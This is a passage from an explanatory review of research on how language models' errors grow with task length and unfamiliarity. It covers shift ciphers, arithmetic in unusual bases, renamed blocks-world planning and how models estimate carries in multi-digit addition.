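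Even the way errors combine is uncertain, because setting α to 1/2 fits about as well as setting it to 1. The paper compares the two in detail on repeated multiplying and adding, where α = 1/2 fits Flash and R1 slightly better and α = 1 fits Pro slightly better. It argues for α = 1 because that gives more plausible values of q. Every number in this task lies between −9 and 9, so at most 19 values can compete at each step. For Flash, q is about 14 with α = 1 but 53 with α = 1/2. This is a reasonable way to choose between two versions of the theory, but it assumes the theory is right. If the curve can't show whether errors are related or unrelated, it is unlikely to show what procedure produced them.

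The theory also predicts more than the shape of the curve. If models go wrong because they attend to irrelevant tokens, labelling the tokens should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this by asking Flash to multiply numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with a power of x, such as x² for the hundreds digit. The length at which rc² = 1 rose from 7 digits to 16, and Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. This supports their explanation, but the new prompt also replaced row-by-row multiplication with a column-by-column method, which may be easier for other reasons.

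### A steeper drop

A second attempt to fit the curve led to a different formula. *How Focused Are LLMs?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of the time on three repetitive tasks, without access to tools. In the first, the model replaces each letter in a string with the next in a short alphabet, so with the letters A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB. In the second, it adds two numbers of equal length. In the third, it multiplies two strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z from quantum mechanics, position by position according to a fixed table, and keeps track of an overall factor of 1, −1, i or −i.

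If a model simply repeated the same operation with a constant error rate, accuracy would fall exponentially with the length of the answer, N. Hou and colleagues instead found nearly perfect accuracy on short answers and then a sudden drop, typically somewhere between 10 and 100 tokens. They describe it with the formula

accuracy = exp(−bN × g^(N − 1))

Here b is the basic error rate and g is the factor by which the error rate grows with each extra token. If g is 1, accuracy follows the ordinary exponential curve. If g is even slightly larger, the error rate grows exponentially and accuracy drops sharply.

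The next table compares the three formulas. All of them give 63.2% at a length of 100, and the last two also agree at 50.

| Length | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 79.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 150 | 50.3% | 35.9% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 40.0% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| 400 | 16.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% |

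The last two formulas differ most on long tasks, but a larger q also makes Raju and Netrapalli's curve steeper. With q = 14, accuracy on very long tasks falls by a factor of about 16,000 when the length doubles, which in practice looks like a sudden collapse. The two formulas can therefore be hard to tell apart where accuracy is not close to 100% or zero.

Besides fitting a curve, Hou and colleagues ran a test in which they split long strings of quantum symbols into two or three pieces, had the model process each piece separately, and joined the results. If errors were independent, splitting would not improve accuracy. In the table's first column, two halves of length 50 would both be right 0.795 × 0.795 = 63.2% of the time, the same as one string of length 100. Under their formula, splitting the string in half would raise accuracy from 63.2% to 96.4%.

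When answers were scored only on the symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash both improved about as much as the formula predicted. When the overall factor had to be right too, Pro stayed close to the prediction but Flash improved less, probably because splitting and combining added work. So on this task, the error rate per operation depends on how long the whole string is.

This is equally good evidence against an algorithm with a constant error rate and against the simple pattern matcher. A model that has memorised what follows each letter should be just as accurate on each letter in a long string as in a short one. Something else must make each operation less reliable when the task is long.

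Hou and colleagues attribute the growing error rate to interference between tokens. They borrow a model from the physics of magnets, in which every token's correctness randomly influences that of every other token. The number of token pairs grows roughly with the square of the length, so these influences eventually outweigh the guidance from the prompt. They test this model against the accuracy of whole answers. A more direct test would check whether mistakes on different tokens tend to occur together. Their results would also fit an algorithm that becomes noisier as the text grows, or a language model that processes long strings less thoroughly.

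### When models change strategy

A change of strategy can also make accuracy fall faster than independent errors would. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate per step when it follows an algorithm. It follows the algorithm on all 50-step problems but on only half of the 100-step ones, and guesses wrongly on the rest. Its accuracy will be 60.5% at 50 steps and 18.3% at 100. A researcher who assumes it always follows the algorithm will calculate that the error rate per step has risen to 1.7%, although it has stayed at 1%.

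In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes directly by examining what models wrote before answering. They gave models a grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could generate the string. For example, a grammar might allow S to become A B, A to become C D, and B to become E F, with C, D, E and F standing for the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar generates t43 t51 t66 t72 but not the same symbols in another order.

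The researchers generated 200 grammars at random, with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and tested eight models on strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 70.4%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 53.9%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to about chance on the largest grammars. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better on larger grammars.

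On short strings, the models often used a valid method. In one example, GPT-4.1 mini tried the possible ways to split a five-symbol string, applied one rule three times in a row, and found a complete derivation. On harder problems, the models often guessed based on irrelevant features, such as the string's length. One model happened to be right when it rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

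To measure this shift, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models as either rule-based or guessing. The share of rule-based answers peaked on fairly short strings, then fell quickly. The reasoning's length also peaked early, at around a tenth of the token limit, then declined. Standard algorithms for this problem need about eight times as many steps when the string doubles in length, so a model that kept using one should have written much more on longer strings.

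These results show a change in strategy more clearly than an accuracy curve can. But they depend on the written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and on GPT-5's judgement, although the researchers checked its classifications. The change is more likely to be real because the guessing appears just as the reasoning gets shorter.

OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so Petty and colleagues had only its length. The length followed the same pattern, and they conclude that these models also begin to guess, which they call "quiet quitting". Shorter reasoning is better evidence here than in Tower of Hanoi that the models stopped running a full algorithm, because a model can't continue its work in a final answer of "yes" or "no" as it can in a list of moves. But shorter reasoning doesn't show what the models did instead.

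The models also made different kinds of mistakes, which overall accuracy doesn't show. A model that searches for a derivation but sometimes overlooks a rule will tend to answer "no" when the right answer is "yes". It should rarely find a derivation that doesn't exist. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 more often erred by answering "no", which is consistent with this kind of search but also with a habit of answering "no". GPT-4.1 mini and nano instead answered "yes" to almost all of the longest strings, which is hard to explain by mistakes in a search.

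Petty and colleagues also found that most models had trouble with the same grammars and strings, even among problems of similar size. Random slips would not produce this agreement if the problems took equal work, but grammars of similar size can require different amounts of searching. A shared preference for one answer can also create agreement. Models that tend to answer "no" will all do badly on strings that the grammar generates, even if they have nothing else in common.

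## Do errors follow the number of steps or the familiarity of the problem?

Larger problems take more steps, but they are also rarer in training text. That text will contain 12 × 12 far more often than almost any of the 81 million pairs of 4-digit factors. If a model's errors rise with problem size, the cause may be rarity rather than the number of steps. Dziri and colleagues suspected this when they counted how often the parts of a calculation appeared in training.

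In counting tasks, the effects of the number of steps and the familiarity of the answer are hard to separate. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, report that GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one example but also answered "30" when there were 29. The later journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tested five models on lists of up to 100 words. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are common numbers in text. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the right number was and 0.70 with its size. But small numbers are also common, so each correlation partly reflects the other.

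Researchers can separate the effects of step count and familiarity by finding a task whose most common version is not its easiest, or by keeping the number of steps the same and changing how familiar the problem looks.

### A cipher that is both laborious and common

Prabhakar and colleagues used shift ciphers, in which a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. The most common shifts in web text are 1, 3 and 13. Tutorials use 1 because it is the simplest and 3 because Julius Caesar used it, while people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of 13 also moves each letter as far as possible from the original, counting in either direction, so a model that steps through the alphabet should make the most errors on it.

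Prabhakar and colleagues worked out how accuracy should vary with the shift k under different procedures. A model that only steps backward takes k steps per letter. One that steps in the shorter direction takes min(k, 26 − k). A model that has memorised particular ciphers should do best on the common ones. The percentages below are illustrative and assume a seven-letter word and a 1% chance of error at each step.

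| Procedure | Shift 1 | Shift 12 | Shift 13 | Shift 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping backward only | 93% | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| Stepping the shorter way | 93% | 43% | 40% | 93% |
| Recalling known ciphers | High | Low | Highest | Low |

If a model instead leans towards likely text, it should decode common words better than nonsense, whatever the shift.

To test these predictions, Prabhakar and colleagues sorted seven-letter strings into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigned them. The most probable group included "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable included "xcbrouw". Every string consisted of one three-letter token and one four-letter token, so differences in how the strings split into tokens could not explain the results. They then had GPT-4 decode 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts.

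When asked for the answer alone, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. When the prompt had it decode one letter per line, it averaged 32%. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again between 20 and 25. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns. GPT-4's accuracy also rose with the probability of the answer, from 26% on the least probable strings to 70% on the most probable.

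The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the odds of a correct answer:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × log P(encoded text) + b₂ × log P(answer) + b₃ × frequency of the shift + b₄ × k + b₅ × min(k, 26 − k)

Every factor except the probability of the encoded text had a significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combines memorisation, a preference for probable text and noisy reasoning in both directions.

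The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because with 12,500 answers even small effects can be statistically significant. Those answers also come from only 25 shifts, and 13 is the only shift that is both common and far from the original letter. Still, accuracy varied among the rare shifts, so how common a shift is can't be the whole explanation.

### Does GPT-4 step through the alphabet?

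Under the noisy-reasoning explanation, GPT-4 steps from letter to letter, but it never writes those steps down. When it decodes f as s, it writes only "f -> s", so the 13 steps between the two letters would have to happen inside the network.

Instead of taking those steps, GPT-4 may have learned which letter lies k places from another, so that each letter takes only one lookup. It could have learned this better for letters that are close together because they often appear side by side in alphabetical lists. Accuracy would then still be high for shifts near 1 and 25 and low in the middle, as min(k, 26 − k) predicts.

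The researchers also gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with numbers, in which 5, 6, 13, 11 with a shift of 13 becomes 18, 19, 0, 24. GPT-4 was almost perfect at every shift, which they take as evidence that it has the core abilities needed for the cipher. However, the prompt shows how to subtract the shift and wrap around at 26, which takes one subtraction whether the shift is 2 or 12. So GPT-4 could compute the same function with an algorithm whose number of steps doesn't depend on min(k, 26 − k).

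GPT-4's wrong letters are more informative than its accuracy. With a shift of 20, the letter u stands for a, which is 20 places back or six places forward. GPT-4 sometimes moved six places back instead and wrote o. For shifts of 20 to 23, its letters clustered around both the correct shift k and the mistaken shift 26 − k. Prabhakar and colleagues infer that it mixes up the two directions.

This mistake doesn't require stepping through the alphabet either, since someone who subtracts instead of adding also makes it. The same two clusters appeared when the prompt told GPT-4 to turn letters into numbers and subtract. If GPT-4 had been counting through the alphabet and miscounted, we would expect most of its wrong answers to be neighbouring letters.

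Part of the peak at 13 may not come from memorisation. Moving 13 places forward or 13 places back leads to the same letter, so mixing up the directions causes no error there.

### Right words from wrong letters

Prabhakar and colleagues also compared GPT-4's final answer with the letters it wrote line by line. Each column of the table gives the results for 100 strings.

| | Shift 4, probable | Shift 4, improbable | Shift 13, probable | Shift 13, improbable |
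|---|---|---|---|---|
| All written letters correct | 26 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Final answer correct | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |
| Final answer correct despite a wrong letter | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote all seven letters correctly equally often for common words and nonsense. The gap between 70% and 26% appeared only when it combined the letters into a final answer. The advantage of 13 over 4 also appeared at that step, since the written letters were correct less often at 13. These are only two of the 25 shifts, and others may differ. Prabhakar and colleagues report that final answers were generally less accurate than the written letters, but in this table that is true only for improbable strings at a shift of 4.

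The written letters alone fit noisy stepping better than the final answers do, but not well. Across both groups, GPT-4 got all seven letters right 23.5% of the time at a shift of 4. If each step had the same chance of error at a shift of 13, GPT-4 would have got all seven right less than 1% of the time, but it did so 16% of the time.

GPT-4 sometimes changed the letters it had decoded so that they spelled a real word. If it had decoded S, T, A, Z, it might answer STAY, which fixes the error if the Z was a mistake but creates one if the message really was STAZ. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for a shift of 13, GPT-4 may also map the coded word directly to an answer, and that its final output depends on both this answer and the letters it has written.

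However, when the researchers told GPT-4 to think about each letter but write an asterisk instead, its performance fell to about the level it had without written steps. But changing the worked example had much less effect. Accuracy stayed about the same when the example's letters were random, or when it showed a shift of 14 but described a shift of 13. So GPT-4 seems to have used the example mainly as a format and got its method for decoding letters from elsewhere.

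### When text is improbable

McCoy and colleagues had predicted such effects from the way language models learn. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

P(question | answer) × P(answer)

In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so fit alone should determine the answer. But a network never estimates this fit perfectly, so how common a message is can also influence the result. Suppose the decoded letters favour STAZ over STAY by 20 to 1, but STAY is 1,000 times more common. The model should then give STAY 50 times the probability of STAZ.

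GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable sentences encoded with a shift of 13, mostly without written steps, but only 13% of improbable ones, which were grammatical sentences with their words shuffled. When one word in an ordinary sentence had been replaced by an unlikely one, GPT-4 often restored the likely word. For example, it decoded "their names were chanted for security reasons" as "their names were changed for security reasons".

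McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but less than 3% on each of the other 22. Neither random error nor confusion about the direction of the shift explains why GPT-4 could undo a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2, which takes fewer steps. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had no general method for shift ciphers when it answered directly. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have had a more general method.

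The other tasks showed similar gaps. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, and 53% of the time when it was not. The models were also better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which McCoy and colleagues estimate is 150 times rarer in web text. GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. An algorithm for linear functions would use one multiplication and one addition in both cases.

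### What changed with reasoning models

Most of these tests asked for direct answers, so they provide little evidence about models that reason at length. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of them on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* and found that answer probability still affected accuracy. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

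The gap between common and rare tasks shrank much more. On the original problems, o1-preview did about equally well on both versions of each task, but its accuracy was close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference. On lists in which every word began with "i", it again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. A cipher shift of 13 was easier than a shift of 12 only when the message was improbable.

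The number of hidden reasoning tokens showed differences between tasks that accuracy did not. When o1-preview formed acronyms, it was right 100% of the time using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second letter, but it wrote far more tokens for the second version. It also wrote more tokens for a cipher with a shift of 12 than for one with a shift of 13, although a shift of 12 should take slightly less work if the model steps through the alphabet. It may have recalled the common shift of 13 but had to work out the rarer shift of 12, although checking an uncertain answer would also take more tokens.

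### The same addition in another base

Changing the number base also separates steps from familiarity. In base 9 the digits go up to 8, and a 1 in the next column stands for nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 25, we add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 73. In base 10 the answer is 72, and we get it with the same additions and the same carry.

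In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases and told it to think step by step. They also tested it on longer numbers, and on two-digit additions with 16 worked examples in the prompt.

| Base | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 2 digits, with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 24.0% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 32.2% | 14.6% | 88.4% |
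| 10 | 98.2% | 87.1% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 24.2% | 8.9% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 33.2% | 9.1% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did much worse outside base 10, though it had some grasp of the notation, since it could usually name the next number in every base. On two-digit numbers, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. On four-digit numbers, however, it did no better in base 16 than in base 11, and worse than in base 9.

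Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the bases may not be equally hard. For instance, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 has one more digit to learn. But these differences can hardly explain a drop in accuracy from 98% to 39%. With random digits, the last column produces a carry 44% of the time in base 9 and 45% in base 10.

Addition takes the same number of steps in base 9 as in base 10 only if the model adds directly in the given base. A model that converts both numbers to base 10, adds them and converts the answer back takes more steps in base 9. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about melodies, which a musician may recall in the usual key and then transpose. In their view, needing such extra steps would suggest that the model had learned the task too narrowly. This is fair, but a model that takes the extra steps is still following an algorithm.

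They also point out that accuracy falls more slowly with length in base 10, which they attribute to memorisation. A noisy algorithm could produce the same difference. If the model gets each column right 96% of the time in base 10 and 70% of the time in another base, then accuracy falls from 92% on two columns to 85% on four in base 10, and from 49% to 24% in the other base.

The effect of worked examples is harder to explain by pure memorisation. A single example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. One example can't supply the answers to 1,000 different sums, so GPT-4 must already have had some usable procedure that the original prompt didn't bring out. In base 9, one example raised accuracy only to 48.1%, and a gap remained even with 16 examples.

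An unfamiliar version of a task can also be harder for a reason that has little to do with the main skill. *Reasoning or Reciting?* prompted similar tests on analogies between strings of letters, and GPT-4 failed the unusual ones. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) traced these failures to difficulty counting positions in a list. When GPT-4 could run code to count, it solved the analogies about as well as people do.

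### Blocks with other names

Planning problems allow an even cleaner comparison, because renaming everything in a problem doesn't change its structure. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests, includes a version of blocks world in which picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking it "overcome" and unstacking it "feast". Every plan that solves the original problem also solves the renamed one once we swap the words.

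*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on original and renamed versions of 600 problems with three to five blocks. Among models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B solved the most original problems, 62.6%, but none of these models reached 5% on the renamed ones. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in both versions, in about a quarter of a second each.

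o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Since the renamed problems had been public for two years, Valmeekam and colleagues also made a version with random strings for names, and o1-preview solved 37.3%. That version used a different prompt format, and random strings split into more tokens, so the further drop may not be due to unfamiliarity alone. In a second type of planning problem, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), its accuracy fell from 94% to 52% after renaming.

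o1-preview also did worse on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 problems with ordinary names that needed 20 to 40 steps, compared with 97.8% of those that needed 2 to 16. Both differences are compatible with a noisy algorithm if its error rate can depend on the names. On a ten-step plan, 97.8% accuracy corresponds to an error rate of about 0.2% per step, and 52.8% to about 6%. But an algorithm for blocks world treats "attack" and "pick up" alike, so the roughly thirtyfold rise in the error rate would need a separate explanation.

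Newer models depend less on familiar names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more standard planning tasks than leading conventional planners, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known planner. The strongest models kept "substantial capability" on tasks without meaningful names, which suggests that they can plan without matching familiar words.

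Familiarity can still affect how many tokens reasoning models use. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B did well on both the ordinary and renamed versions of blocks world. But its successful solutions to the renamed problems typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, much more than on the ordinary ones. Accuracy alone would not have shown most of this difference, as was the case with o1-preview's acronyms.

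### What a mixed result means

A model's errors can depend on both the number of steps and the familiarity of the problem, though the two explanations are often treated as rivals. GPT-4 did worse on longer additions in every base, and worse in unfamiliar bases at every length. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum.

Several processes could produce such a mixture. A model might recall some answers and calculate others, as Siegler's children did. It might always run the same algorithm but make more mistakes on unfamiliar symbols. Or it might calculate an answer and then adjust it towards more likely text, as GPT-4 seems to have done when it gave the right word after writing a wrong letter. In the last case, a model can have a sound procedure for each letter and still answer with a word that doesn't match the letters it wrote.

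Familiarity can also help a model find the right algorithm. In one blocks-world problem from *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini had to move block b3, which lay under seven others. The problem listed the blocks' positions in no particular order. According to a summary of its reasoning, Gemini planned to trace the stack and then named all seven blocks. The researchers think it looked for stacks because it recognised blocks world. If so, renaming the problem might lower accuracy by making it harder to tell which algorithm to use, even though the model can carry that algorithm out.

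If a model makes far more errors on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones with the same number of steps, that is strong evidence against a single algorithm with a fixed error rate. It is much weaker evidence against the model using algorithms at all, because a model that chooses its method by recognising the problem would show the same effect. If errors increase with the number of steps among equally familiar problems, that is evidence against pure recall, but the cipher shows that the steps we count may not be the ones the model takes.

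## Which steps go wrong in arithmetic?

Dawson's error evidence, the wrong answers themselves, is especially useful in addition because each digit of the answer belongs to one column of the problem. We can therefore compare a wrong answer digit by digit with the one a particular procedure would produce. For example, 188 + 277 is 465. If a model answers 365, that is the answer someone would get by adding column by column and forgetting the last carry. If the model relied on similar sums in its training data, there would be no particular reason for its answer to be off by exactly 100.

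### Adding from the right or estimating from the left

A model that answers directly has to write the leftmost digit first, although the school method computes it last. The model could compute all the carries internally before writing that digit, or it could estimate from the digits further right whether a carry will arrive.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe what the model would have to estimate. They define the carry potential of a column as

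Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on, without carries. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. The potential is the sum of the numbers formed by the lower digits, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, divided by 100.

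When the potential is 1.51, an estimate can be off by 0.4 in either direction and still give the right carry, but an estimate only 0.01 too high gives the wrong carry if the potential is 0.99. The risky sums for an estimator are therefore those with a potential close to a whole number, not those with the most carries.

| | 144 + 255 | 188 + 277 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 399 | 465 |
| Number of carries | 0 | 2 |
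| Potential into the hundreds | 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99 | 1.5 + 0.15 = 1.65 |
| Adding from the right and sometimes forgetting a carry | Easier, with no carry to forget | Harder |
| Estimating the carry from the left | Harder, just below the threshold of 1 | Easier, well above the threshold of 1 |

Both sums have three columns and the same hundreds digits. If a model makes more mistakes on one than the other, the length of the numbers can't be the reason.

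### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested sums of both kinds on Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all small models that write one digit per token. They propose that a model works out each digit from its own column and the next column to the right, and ignores everything beyond that. If the digits in the next column add up to 8 or less, there can't be a carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there must be one. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further right, which the model ignores, so it has to guess.

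The models did well on sums like 252 + 163 = 415, in which the tens produce a carry by themselves. They often got the first digit wrong on sums like 256 + 142 = 398, which have no carries but whose tens add up to 9. We would expect this result if the models were estimating, and the opposite if they were forgetting carries. The models also had trouble with sums like 246 + 155 = 401, in which a carry from the units passes through the tens, although the larger Gemma did better on these than the rule predicts.

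Some wrong answers fit either procedure. For 246 + 155, Baeumel and colleagues give the example of 391, which could come from an estimator that missed the carry or from someone who used the school method and forgot to carry the 1 from the units. Their example for 256 + 142 is 400, which doesn't fit one false carry in the school method, because that would give 408 or 498. They think a model that has wrongly started with a 4 picks the remaining digits to keep the whole number close to the right value.

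Gemma-2-9B is more accurate than the rule allows. With random digits, the tens add up to 9 in 10% of sums, and whether they carry then depends on the units. A model that guesses at random in those cases gets the first digit right 95% of the time overall, and one that always guesses "no carry" gets it right 95.5% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues put the figure for random guessing at 97.4%, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, although 9 is the most common. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8% of first digits right, so it must use the units column at least sometimes. Mistral-7B got 94.0% and Gemma-2-2B got 92.2%, which is consistent with the rule.

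Baeumel and colleagues also used a simple classifier to predict the last digit of the answer from the activations of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B while the models were writing the first digit. It was right less than 24% of the time, which is better than the 10% expected by chance but far from reliable.

A causal intervention on Gemma-2-9B gave stronger evidence that the model uses the next column. While the model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activity of neurons linked to the tens digit with their activity on 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. Over 200 such cases, the probability of the original hundreds digit (5 in this example) fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit (6) rose by about 49 points.

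Llama 3 writes up to three digits per token, so it needs to anticipate a carry only at the border between two tokens, but it had the same weakness there. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds into the thousands. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern.

The next column determines the carry less often when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the columns beyond the next one can contribute up to 3, so the carry is uncertain whenever the next column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. As the number of addends increased, the three single-digit models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts, though somewhat faster with eight or more. Accuracy can therefore decline steadily on bigger problems even if the model keeps using the same rule, because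 the rule covers a smaller share of the cases.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen and colleagues propose a more gradual version of the same idea. In their account, the model takes all the lower columns into account but estimates the potential imprecisely, and then rounds down. They assume that the error in the estimate follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of the potential, then

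chance of a wrong carry = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance that the estimate falls below the whole number it should round down to, and the second is the chance that it reaches the next whole number. This formula predicts which digits within an answer go wrong, whereas Raju and Netrapalli's two-parameter formula predicts how often answers of a given length are wrong.

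Wen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, solve 10,000 problems that each involved adding three 10-digit numbers, without writing out any steps. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that no mistake could result from an earlier one. In one sample of 705 wrong digits, 657 were off by one, as they would be if the model had misjudged a carry by one.

As the formula predicts, the error rate was highest when the potential was close to a whole number and lowest when it was about halfway between two. With σ at about 0.05, the formula explained 80% of the variation in error rates (R² = 0.80). The table gives the error rates the formula predicts for this σ.

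| Potential | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 42% |
| 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 2.3% |
| 1.50 | Practically zero |

Occasional slips in using the school method would not produce this pattern. A model that sometimes failed to carry would go wrong just as often at a potential of 1.5 as at 1.01, since both require a carry of 1. A model that sometimes miscounted a column by one would get some carries wrong when the potential is near a whole number, because it could count a column that adds up to 9 as 10. But it would also write a wrong digit in the miscounted column, whatever that column's potential, so its error rate would not fall nearly to zero between the peaks.

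The formula also fits two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, with an R² of about 0.7. For Qwen3-4B, the best value of σ rose to 0.12 when the model added four numbers and 0.25 when it added five. At σ = 0.25, even a potential halfway between two whole numbers has an error rate of almost 5%. The noise therefore depends on the problem, and the formula doesn't explain why it grows.

The formula also doesn't account for all of the mistakes. Averaged over random digits, a σ of 0.05 implies a wrong carry in about 4% of columns. Answers have ten or eleven digits, so fewer than half should contain a mistake, but Qwen3-4B got 72% of the answers in the test set wrong. Wen and colleagues note that the first and last columns don't follow the same pattern as those in between, and that a minority of errors come from adding the digits within a column incorrectly.

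The two accounts of how models anticipate carries make different predictions for sums like 140 + 250 and 144 + 255. In both sums, the tens digits add up to 9, so a model that looks only one column ahead should be equally likely to get either one wrong. But the potentials are 0.90 and 0.99, so a noisy estimator should rarely fail on the first sum and often fail on the second. The two research groups tested different models, so Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B might behave one way and Qwen3-4B the other.

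### Does the model know the right digit?

Wen and colleagues also examined the vectors in Qwen3-4B's last layer, which form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, the vectors separate by carry. For example, vectors for a 3 that comes from a column sum of 3 with no carry are separate from those for a 3 that comes from a column sum of 2 and a carry of 1. Vectors with the same column sum lie along a path from one digit's cluster to the next, ordered by carry potential. Most mistakes lie in the gaps between clusters.

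The researchers pushed individual vectors along one of these paths. It took a push of about 0.5 to turn a correct 5, with a potential of 2.36, into a 4, but only about 0.1 for a wrong 5, with a potential of 1.96. This is what we would expect if the wrong digit resulted from a narrow misjudgement of the carry. But the push was made in the last layer, along a path between typical vectors for 4 and typical vectors for 5, so it would have changed the output however the model had arrived at it. The result doesn't show where or how the network computes the potential.

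In a correction test that separated the carry from the rest of the column, the researchers trained one small network to read the column sum from the vectors in Qwen3-4B's last layer and another to read the carry potential. They replaced any digit the model produced that did not fit the column sum plus a plausible carry. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56% and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%.

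The gain is small, and a network they trained to read off the correct digit directly did almost as well, at 89.13%. Replacing one of the two readings with its true value was more informative. In a version of the test that allowed no margin for error in the carry, the two readings together gave 86.7% correct digits. Using the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, while using the true carry raised it to 96.0%. So the model's activations usually contain a good value for the column sum even when the answer is wrong, and the carry is less reliable.

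This is partial evidence that Qwen3-4B learned an algorithm. The model represents the column sum and the carry, two of the intermediate values that the school method requires, and combines them in the right way. But it seems to get the carry by estimating a quantity that the school method never uses. A noisy version of the school method therefore describes how the model adds within columns, but not how it carries between them.

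### Close carries in long sums

Larger models make similar mistakes on much longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) at Google tested leading models from 2025 on adding two numbers of equal length, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked for only the answer, though some models may have reasoned in hidden text first. Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It still made mistakes when it didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly.

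Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit in each answer, reading from the left. They counted it as a close-carry error if it was one too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or if it was one too low and that column added up to 10. Unlike Baeumel and colleagues, they included any incoming carry in the column's sum. For 11 + 19 = 30, for instance, any answer in the twenties counts, because the units add up to 10.

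They also looked for misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For example, shifting 555,555 one place to the left before adding 123,456 gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. They counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would meet this condition about 0.002% of the time.

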